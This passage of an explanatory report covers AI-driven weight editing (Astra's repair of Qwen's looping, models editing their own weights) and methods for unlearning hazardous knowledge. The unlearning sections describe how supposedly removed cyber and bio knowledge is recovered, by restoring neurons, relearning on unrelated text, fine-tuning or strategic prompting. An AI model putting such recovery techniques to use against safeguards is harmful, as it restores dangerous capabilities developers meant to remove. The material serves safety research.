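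The small text models were harder. Astra named the right language in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 with three languages to choose from. It did better at finding the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the measured heads in all three models. It used a method that Elhage and colleagues had published for this purpose.

The flattery test is the closest to what a safety auditor would want, because the task is to detect a hidden habit in a model. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the flattering version of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, from the weights alone. It was right on all three pairs once it could see the model's attention patterns on texts that Astra chose. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

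### Repairing and writing game players

The controller in the repair experiment had to back a car up before jumping it over a strip, and it failed all 256 attempts. Without using tools, Astra read the trained weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. This is evidence from only one edit on one task.

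For three simplified Atari games, Astra wrote a whole network in one reply without seeing a game played. The researchers compared its scores with those of networks they had trained for 500 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard form of reinforcement learning). In Breakout, Astra's network averaged 517.4 points and the trained network averaged 25.3. Astra's network scored slightly lower than the trained one in Asterix, 53.2 to 55.2, and much lower in Seaquest, 53.1 to 88.9.

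When Astra could test its work 50 times while writing a network to play Go on a small board, the network won 70% to 79% of games against a trained network of the same size. Without any tests, Astra's network won 26% to 43%.

Astra wrote these networks by designing a program and translating it into weights. The Breakout program calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Maier points out that this is a real ability but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. He would have liked to see the same program run as ordinary code, which might have scored just as well.

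Kim later used the approach to build part of a language model. Another language model wrote a program that turned statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into tables that make up 97% of the new model's stored weights. Gradient descent still had to train the rest.

### The Qwen repair

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, has a "thinking" mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the length limit, a problem its documentation mentions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

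The researchers asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. They did not say how, although ZhiW notes that the prompt named looping as a possible problem. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed what Astra did from the logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
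2. It made a steering vector from these texts in the usual way, as a difference of averages at one layer, and scaled it to length 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the residual stream shifts when the model loops.
3. Instead of adding a vector at run time, it changed the output vectors of some neurons in the MLP layers numbered 15 and 19 so that they no longer pushed the residual stream that way.

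If w is a neuron's output vector, the dot product u · w measures how far the neuron pushes the model toward looping when it is active. Astra replaced each chosen w with

w − α(u · w)u

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, u = (1, 0) and w = (0.3, 0.8). The neuron writes 0.3 along the loop direction, so

- with α = 1, w becomes (0, 0.8), and the neuron no longer pushes toward looping
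- with α = 6, w becomes (0.3 − 1.8, 0.8) = (−1.5, 0.8), and the neuron pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push toward it

In both cases the other part of the vector, 0.8, stays the same.

Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
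| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| All neurons, a random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| The 64 neurons per layer that wrote most along u in loops, α = 6 | 55% |

The random-direction control shows that disturbing these layers is not enough by itself to stop the loops. Reversing the push probably works better than removing it because other parts of the network still write along u, and the reversed neurons can cancel some of that.

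Astra chose the last version. Each output vector has 1,024 numbers, so editing 64 neurons in each of two layers changes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The edit has a larger effect when the neurons are more active, which is when it is most needed. In four recorded loops, TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* found that the effect was two to four times as large inside the loop as in the rest of the same answer.

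The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the score rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had worked only on mathematics.

According to Franzen, the process took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. The researchers ran Astra only once at each limit on test runs, so it is unclear whether the process is repeatable. A higher limit did not always improve the results. With 25 test runs instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with 10.

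### An obstacle removed

Takehi and colleagues write that the edit let Qwen finish answers it could already work out. It did not teach the model any mathematics, and their control experiment supports this. They gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The sixfold gain also depends on a low starting score. Qwen's developers ship the model with thinking off. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored 44% on MATH-500 in a test by the researcher Carlos Toledo, with thinking off and other recommended settings. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) gives a range of 44% to 52% for an independent test with the original token limit. A user could therefore have got about the same score by changing a setting, without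 editing the weights.

None of the eight experiments tried to change a fact, such as who runs Halden Shipping. Looping was an unusually easy fault to work on because it has an obvious symptom, it affects nearly every answer, and changing one direction in two layers is enough to reduce it. A fact that the model recalls along several paths has none of these advantages.

### The same edit from a linear program

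Maier complained that nobody had compared Astra's edit with ways to stop the loops that took less work. Barry supplied one four days later. Astra had found the direction u in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours deciding which neurons to change and by how much. Barry realized that this decision is close to a standard optimization problem.

Every edited vector changes by some multiple of u, so one number per neuron describes the whole edit to a layer. Call these numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and collect them in a vector v. If h holds the neurons' activations at some token, the edit adds (v · h)u to the residual stream there. A good edit makes v · h clearly negative at looping tokens and keeps it near zero at productive ones. Barry took both kinds of token from the model's own answers and set up this problem:

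minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to

- v · h ≤ −δ at every looping token
- −ε ≤ v · h ≤ ε at every productive token

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping, and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance to productive text. The problem is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimize and the conditions involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems without trial and error. In practice no v meets every condition, so Barry allows violations and penalizes them.

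Suppose that a layer has three neurons, with activations (1, 2, 0) at a looping token and (1, 0, 1) at a productive one, and that δ = 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (0, −0.5, 0). It pushes by −1 at the looping token, has no effect at the productive one, and uses only the second neuron. Minimizing this sum tends to produce zeros, so the program determines which neurons to edit as well as by how much.

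Barry kept the eight most useful neurons in each layer and solved the problem again for those. Each solution took about a minute. The table gives percentage scores from his own tests, which differ slightly from the original ones.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program with Astra's u | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
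| Linear program with a simpler u | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

The linear program does as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. For the last row, Barry used a simple repetition detector to label tokens in Qwen's answers and took the difference between the two groups' averages, so no language model helped find the direction.

Most of Astra's working time therefore went into a task that a short program does better. Astra's remaining contributions are the diagnosis, the idea of using a loop direction, the texts that define it and the choice of layers. The texts helped. ZhiW found that a direction made from short invented texts worked substantially better than one made from Qwen's real answers, though in Barry's tests the difference was only about four points on each of the mathematics sets. Barry also had the advantage of hindsight, because he started from an edit that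 worked and kept its layers.

Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done exactly what Astra did. That seems right, and it counts against the claim that Astra has a special sense for weights. Still, a model carried out the whole project without a researcher directing each step, which is notable.

### The same repair by gradient descent

Ordinary training is the other comparison. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained a small number of Qwen's weights, those with the largest gradients, on correct answers that the model had written with thinking off. Changing 140 weights raised the model's MATH-500 score in thinking mode from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough.

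Syed also trained weights in random positions. Training 1,398 of them gave a score of 16.3%, barely above the unedited model's. Training 139,750, slightly more than Astra changed, gave 43.4%, about as good as with carefully chosen weights. An edit to 0.016% of the weights is therefore not necessarily precise, because that many weights almost anywhere in the network are enough for this repair, at least when gradient descent sets the values.

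Syed's edits repair the model mostly by making it finish early, while Astra's repair lets it generate long reasoning. The comparison below uses Astra's original settings and counts only answers that were finished and correct.

| Edit | Score within 4,096 tokens | Score within 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 39.5% | 45.7% |

When Syed combined Astra's edit with a larger edit of his own, applied at half strength, the score within 32,768 tokens rose to 62.2%, and answers were about half as long as with Astra's edit alone. The unedited model scored lower than 62.2% in every test with thinking off. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the loops were preventing useful reasoning that users could not get by turning thinking off.

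### A model that edits itself

Later in November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment that let models edit their own weights, using Qwen3.5 in four sizes (2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights). Each model received its own graded answers to practice math problems. It could then run Python code on a copy of its weights up to 200 times and run the model up to 20 times, either to read activations or to test an edit. The software blocked gradients, changes to the output layer and edits that only rescale a whole matrix. The copy that did the reasoning stayed unchanged.

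To judge an edit, the researchers used a paired test. The edited and unedited models answer the same problems, starting from the same random seeds. If a problem gets n answers from each model, its score is

d = (correct answers with the edit − correct answers without it) / n

A problem with three correct answers out of eight before the edit and five after it has d = 0.25. The result of the test is the average of d over all m problems. Its standard error, which shows how far chance could have moved that average, is

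√(sum of (d − average)² / (m(m − 1)))

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because a hard problem is equally hard for both models and drops out of the difference.

In the main experiment, the software checked each proposed edit once on problems the model couldn't see, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. The 27-billion-weight model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The researchers tested the three submitted edits on 490 new problems with eight answers each. Two of them significantly improved on the original model's accuracy, one by 4.0 points and the other by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%.

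Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so the model was not building on its earlier edits. If the sessions were independent, three submitted edits would be in rising order of accuracy one time in six.

The best edit was also very simple: it added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer (a form of attention that uses less computation and carries a running summary of earlier text). Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens is much the same fault that Astra repaired, in a larger model from the same family, so the two studies together provide little evidence about other faults.

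In an earlier session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers had reached the token limit but that 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared activations from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at layer 8, then removed 5% of the difference from that layer's output. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The researchers had supplied a function for this kind of edit, with the same formula as Astra's, so the model only had to find the direction and strength.

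### Repairing planted damage, and the role of scale

A failed attempt to improve an undamaged model is hard to interpret, because there may be nothing an edit could fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also damaged a copy of each model. They replaced eight rows of one MLP matrix with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the originals. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was given only the information that some values were corrupt.

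The damaged 27-billion-weight copy answered nothing correctly. After several wrong guesses, the repairing model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median and found the damaged matrix, where the ratio was 1,397. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy on new problems rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of questions about images, which the repairing model had not used in the repair, the copy recovered 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

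Capping values in the damaged matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the 19 other changes did considerable harm. The fault was also easy to see from the size of the weights, since no other matrix had a value above about 162 times its median. Subtler damage would better test whether the model understands what its weights do.

Smaller models did far worse at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit, and most of its code failed to run. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to their own weights. The 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits at the last moment, while the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

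Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The repair task supports this best, because all four sizes worked under the same conditions and only the largest succeeded. The evidence from self-improvement is weaker. Under the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model also failed to improve itself, though it detected this and undid its edit. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which left time for more tests, but the smaller models were not tested with that limit.

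## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a trained model?

An edit that makes a model name Tomas Lind as head of Halden Shipping may leave Anna Berg's name somewhere in the weights. This hardly matters for a company directory, but it is much more serious if Berg has asked the developer to erase her personal data, or if the old knowledge would help somebody break into a computer network. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge.

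Privacy law prompted much of the early research. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model trained on the data can keep traces of it after the developer deletes the files. Copyrighted text raises a similar problem.

The other main motive is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Developers can screen requests to a model on their own servers, but they can't screen what people do with a downloaded open-weight model. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* also proposes removing any knowledge that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use to gain power. Its examples include known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks, except in models that work on defending against them.

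### Removing and hiding

The surest way to remove knowledge is to retrain the model from scratch without the material, but this is far too expensive to do for each removal request. Developers can lower the cost by splitting the data among several separately trained models and retraining only the affected one, but they have to plan this in advance and usually lose some accuracy. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model, which can remove the knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it.

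If the adjusted model says that it has never heard of Anna Berg, either could be true. Three kinds of evidence can show that the knowledge is still there:

- The model gives the answer when someone asks in a different form.
- Researchers find the answer in the model's activations, or bring it back by reversing a small internal change.
- The answer returns after further training on text that doesn't contain it.

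The last kind of test is especially convincing. If the developer trains the model on biographies of other shipping executives and it then gives Berg's birthplace, the birthplace was probably still in the weights. Training on Berg's biography would show much less, because the model could have learned the birthplace from it. None of these tests can prove that knowledge is gone, since a stronger test might still find it.

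### How unlearning methods work

Most methods use two sets of text, a forget set that covers the unwanted knowledge and a retain set that covers knowledge the model should keep.

The simplest approach is to train against the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error, while *gradient ascent* raises it. With F for the error on the forget set and R for the error on the retain set, the method tries to

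minimize −F + λR

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The error has no upper limit, so the first term can keep pushing until it wrecks the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the push as the unwanted text becomes less likely. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, the strength of the push is proportional to

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before.

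Another approach scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u before training starts and keeps it fixed. If a is the original model's activation vector at a chosen layer and a′ is the new one, RMU minimizes two quantities, as *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* explains:

- ‖a′ − cu‖² on the forget set
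- ‖a′ − a‖² on the retain set

The number c sets the length of the target vector. Training pushes the model's activations for every passage on the forbidden subject toward this same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little useful information. A model trained this way produces gibberish when given an instruction about hazardous biology or cybersecurity. *Circuit breaking*, a related method, trains the model to make its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones.

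Engineers can also try to locate the knowledge and edit it directly. ROME could overwrite an answer, but a hazardous subject involves thousands of facts, so researchers have used sparse autoencoder features that respond to the subject as a whole. One early project tried this on two small Google models. According to MATS, a research training program, setting biology features to zero didn't work, and the researchers had to set them to negative values. Using several features at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports a modified version that preserves harmless knowledge better than RMU. Both sparse autoencoder methods change activations while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can leave out the change.

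### What a score of 25% means

Most tests of unlearning for hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge related to the hazards, and the researchers removed sensitive items before release. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, which would also take planning and practical skill.

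Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so researchers often treat a fall to about 25% as success. But a model that breaks down whenever it reads about cybersecurity will also score about 25%, even if its weights still contain the knowledge.

On the biology questions, a score of 25% may even be suspiciously low. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that knew no biology but had picked up ordinary test-taking habits could do much better than chance. An unlearned model that scores 25% may have lost its ability to process the questions, whether or not it has also lost its knowledge of biology.

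O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. The first drops the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second has 1,076 questions and leaves the options out of the prompt. The researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and check whether the right one has the highest probability.

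### Inside 23 unlearned models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used a similar comparison to test publicly available models that had already gone through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures.

The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

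Recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it, and a model can sometimes do it with partial knowledge. But a model that had lost the knowledge completely should put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if right answers tend to sound more plausible, which is still far less than "most" of the time.

The study found two main ways of hiding knowledge. Some methods install something like a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group, which fits the suspicion that a very low score reflects disruption. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that such triggers also worsen the model's answers to harmless questions that contain words from the forget set.

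Other methods block the answer shortly before the output. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and is then suppressed. These methods multiply the activations of a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, usually by 3 to 50, but by hundreds with TAR. TAR's result is disappointing because its training simulates an attacker trying to restore the knowledge.

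Shone and Dunlap also intervened directly in the models, each of which has about 460,000 neurons in its MLP layers. In several models, returning a few dozen of these neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

The nine models outside the group of 14 are exceptions, but not all of them are evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. Models trained with two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, gave the right answer the highest probability only 32% to 47% of the time, so they are probably among the nine. Unlearning had shifted their activations in one consistent direction on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers canceled that shift, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. Much of the knowledge was therefore still there, even though comparing the answers' probabilities hadn't revealed it.

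Disrupting the neurons that recall a fact produces different results from unlearning. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tried to knock out 18 ordinary facts one at a time, and for 15 of them this took between 44 and 273 neurons. After they disrupted the neurons that recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had apparently lost the answer but could still use the remaining clues, which pointed to a famous Latin American writer. In the 14 unlearned models, by contrast, the preferred answer to most questions didn't change.

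*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes the general conjecture that existing removal methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the knowledge in the model's hidden representations. The study of 23 models supports this for most of the methods it covered, but it used only multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

### What comes back

In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran a test like the one with the shipping executives. They took models that had gone through unlearning, trained them on some of the facts that should have been removed, and tested them on other such facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Relearning can't easily explain this, because the answers were not in the new training text.

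Removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without further training. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but produced the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests, though little can be inferred about the typical rate from this maximum. But this kind of recovery is a problem even for models whose weights are secret, since a user only needs to ask questions.

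Unlearning can also be reversed by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring back the removed knowledge. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore undo the protection without knowing it.

One explanation concerns the curvature of the loss. NPO tends to leave the weights at a sharp minimum of the unlearning objective, where even small changes undo its effect. Sharpness-aware training looks for flatter places. Instead of minimizing the objective L at the weights w, it minimizes the largest value of

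L(w + δ)

over all changes δ up to a chosen length. The survey reports that smoothness of this kind helps against jailbreaks as well as further training.

Other researchers look for the cause in the text or the activations. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of these failures, which suggests that the sentence patterns of new training text can matter as well as its subject. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* focuses on the minor components of a model's representations, the directions in which activations vary little. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) argues that methods relying only on ordinary gradient training deactivate unwanted abilities without removing them. Its method tries to change only the representations specific to the unwanted facts.

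In earlier comparisons, circuit breaking was the most resistant to tampering. But O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards in open-weight models consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training, and often much sooner.

### Leaving the material out

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, developers might do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered the text in two stages:

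1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's forget set for biology. Any training document with two or more of these terms went on to the next stage, and the rest, about 92%, stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the suspicious documents and discarded those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The stronger version skipped the classifier and discarded every suspicious document, which came to 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final phase. The weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded 5.0% of that phase's data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

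The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The table compares them with unfiltered models on which the researchers had used circuit breaking.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four answers | Lower scores than the unfiltered model | Slightly lower scores still |
| Rating each answer separately | About the same as chance | Slightly above the filtered models |
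| After further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | Knowledge soon returned |
| After 10,000 steps of further training on related scientific papers | Substantial resistance | Failed far sooner |
| With the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Answered poorly |

Circuit breaking looks slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice format, but this score alone would lead readers to choose the wrong method, because the circuit-broken models had kept knowledge that the filtered models never learned. The Wikipedia result is the best evidence that this knowledge was hidden, since training on unrelated text could hardly have taught the models so much about biological threats.

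The further training on scientific papers used about 305 million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. The test was demanding because the papers came from WMDP's own forget set, but the list of key terms came from that set too. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep out the knowledge it targets, but it is weaker evidence about hazards that the list doesn't cover. The models were also small, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of WMDP's biology questions right.

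The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the right answers harder to learn. This was not convincingly better than filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports ten times as much resistance to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The filtered models also generalized better from refusal training than an unfiltered model did, which is evidence against the worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Some leading developers already filter their data, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an experiment that removed harmful information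 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

Filtering the training data can't stop a model from using what it reads in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, so the researchers recommend combining the two methods. But none of their models, including those with both protections, withstood an attack that combined further training with a prompt containing the answer.

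This weakness is less serious if a search tool can retrieve the information, because a person could probably retrieve it too, and the model adds less. For a model on the developer's own servers, the weakness could even be useful, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

Developers also have to filter before training, so filtering can't address a request from Anna Berg that arrives a year later, or a danger nobody had thought of. Anthropic reports that deleting a module trained to hold the sensitive knowledge works about as well as never training on the data, but developers must also decide in advance what the module should hold.

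## Can a model be built so that its knowledge is easy to edit?

Ordinary training stores a fact wherever doing so lowers the prediction error, so anyone who wants to edit the fact must first find it. A developer could instead decide before training where some knowledge will go. Researchers have tried confining knowledge of a subject to chosen weights, cutting most of a network's connections, moving facts into lookup tables, and passing predictions through a layer of labeled concepts.

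### Confining a subject to chosen weights

In *gradient routing*, the developer labels some of the training text and controls which weights that text can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by blocking the gradients to all but one of the numbers in the residual stream of the middle layers whenever the next word was "California". That number came to represent California, and raising it at run time made the model write about the state. The words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this spread *absorption*.

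In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a few neurons, then deleted those neurons. The deletion increased the model's prediction error more on ordinary web text than on virology. A little further training repaired most of the general damage and left the model somewhat worse on virology.

*Selective gradient masking* is a stricter version from Anthropic's fellows program. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the subject they want to remove. If the subject is biology, training treats three kinds of text differently:

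1. For text labeled as biology, the software calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
2. For text that clearly isn't about biology, the software switches off the reserved weights while the model processes it. The rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. For everything else, including any biology text that the labels missed, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

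After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

A toy example shows why little knowledge from unlabeled biology text leaks into the ordinary weights. Suppose the model's score for one biology fact is r + f, where r is an ordinary weight and f a reserved one, and the right score is 1. Labeled text changes only f and raises it to 0.9. An unlabeled passage about the same fact then produces an error of only 0.1. Gradient descent splits the correction equally between r and f, so r rises from 0 to 0.05, and deleting f leaves a score of 0.05. If the developer had instead filtered out the labeled text, the model would have learned the whole fact from the unlabeled passage.

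Shilov and colleagues measured the leak by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The share that leaked fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. They also found that Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, even with the masking turned off. But both languages changed the ordinary weights by similar amounts, so the size of the updates can't be the whole explanation.

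The knowledge seems to be gone rather than hidden. The researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then trained it further on text that included biology. The model took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or neighboring fields. A model that had gone through unlearning with RMU took 50.

Even before the deletion, the model had learned biology only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. This is a weakness for a developer who wants to offer the full model to some users and the reduced one to others. Looser masking cut the shortfall to 30%, but the deletion then removed somewhat less biology.

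In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small MLP module to each layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, so that the developer can switch modules on or off for each customer. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. With four modules, one training run replaces five, because filtering the data would require training a separate model for each combination of subjects on offer.

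These methods show where a subject is stored in the model, but not where each fact within it is stored. A developer could delete everything in a "shipping companies" module, but replacing Anna Berg with Tomas Lind would still require a method such as ROME.

### Cutting most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the whole network easier to follow. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to very few others.

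The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The main components have only 41 connections in total, including those 9. An engineer changing the circuit could check the other 32 for side effects, which would be impractical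 in an ordinary network.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model determined how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal, and when they tried one, the model closed too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

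But the researchers picked the circuits that looked simplest, and each took about a day to work out. A circuit that tracks a variable's type was only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to edit an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines worked less well. Each change lasted for only one run, and neither involved a fact about the world.

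### Facts in a lookup table

Engram, a memory module from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes some of the memorizing away from the rest of the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two tokens, and the last three, into row numbers in large tables. The rows together form a vector e. With h for the residual stream and d for its number of dimensions, the module calculates

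gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(Ke) / √d)

and adds gate × Ve to the residual stream, leaving out a small smoothing step. K and V are learned matrices, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't suit the context, the gate is close to zero and little gets through.

Anyone can calculate which rows of these tables "Halden Shipping" uses, without having to search for them, but other phrases share those rows. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose tables have about 16 million rows each. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs, or about 600 for each row, though most pairs never occur. The module looks up each phrase in eight tables, using a different formula for each, so two phrases are unlikely to share all their rows.

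Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory tables in a trained model with 27 billion weights. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss may come from running the model without a part it had in training, but the difference suggests that factual recall relies much more on the tables than reading comprehension does.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, used this kind of memory for editing. They changed only the tables in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which are similar. As in ROME, they first searched for the change δ that made the model give the new answer when added at the subject's last token. They then spread δ over the table entries that the phrase uses, penalizing changes more heavily for entries that other text uses often.

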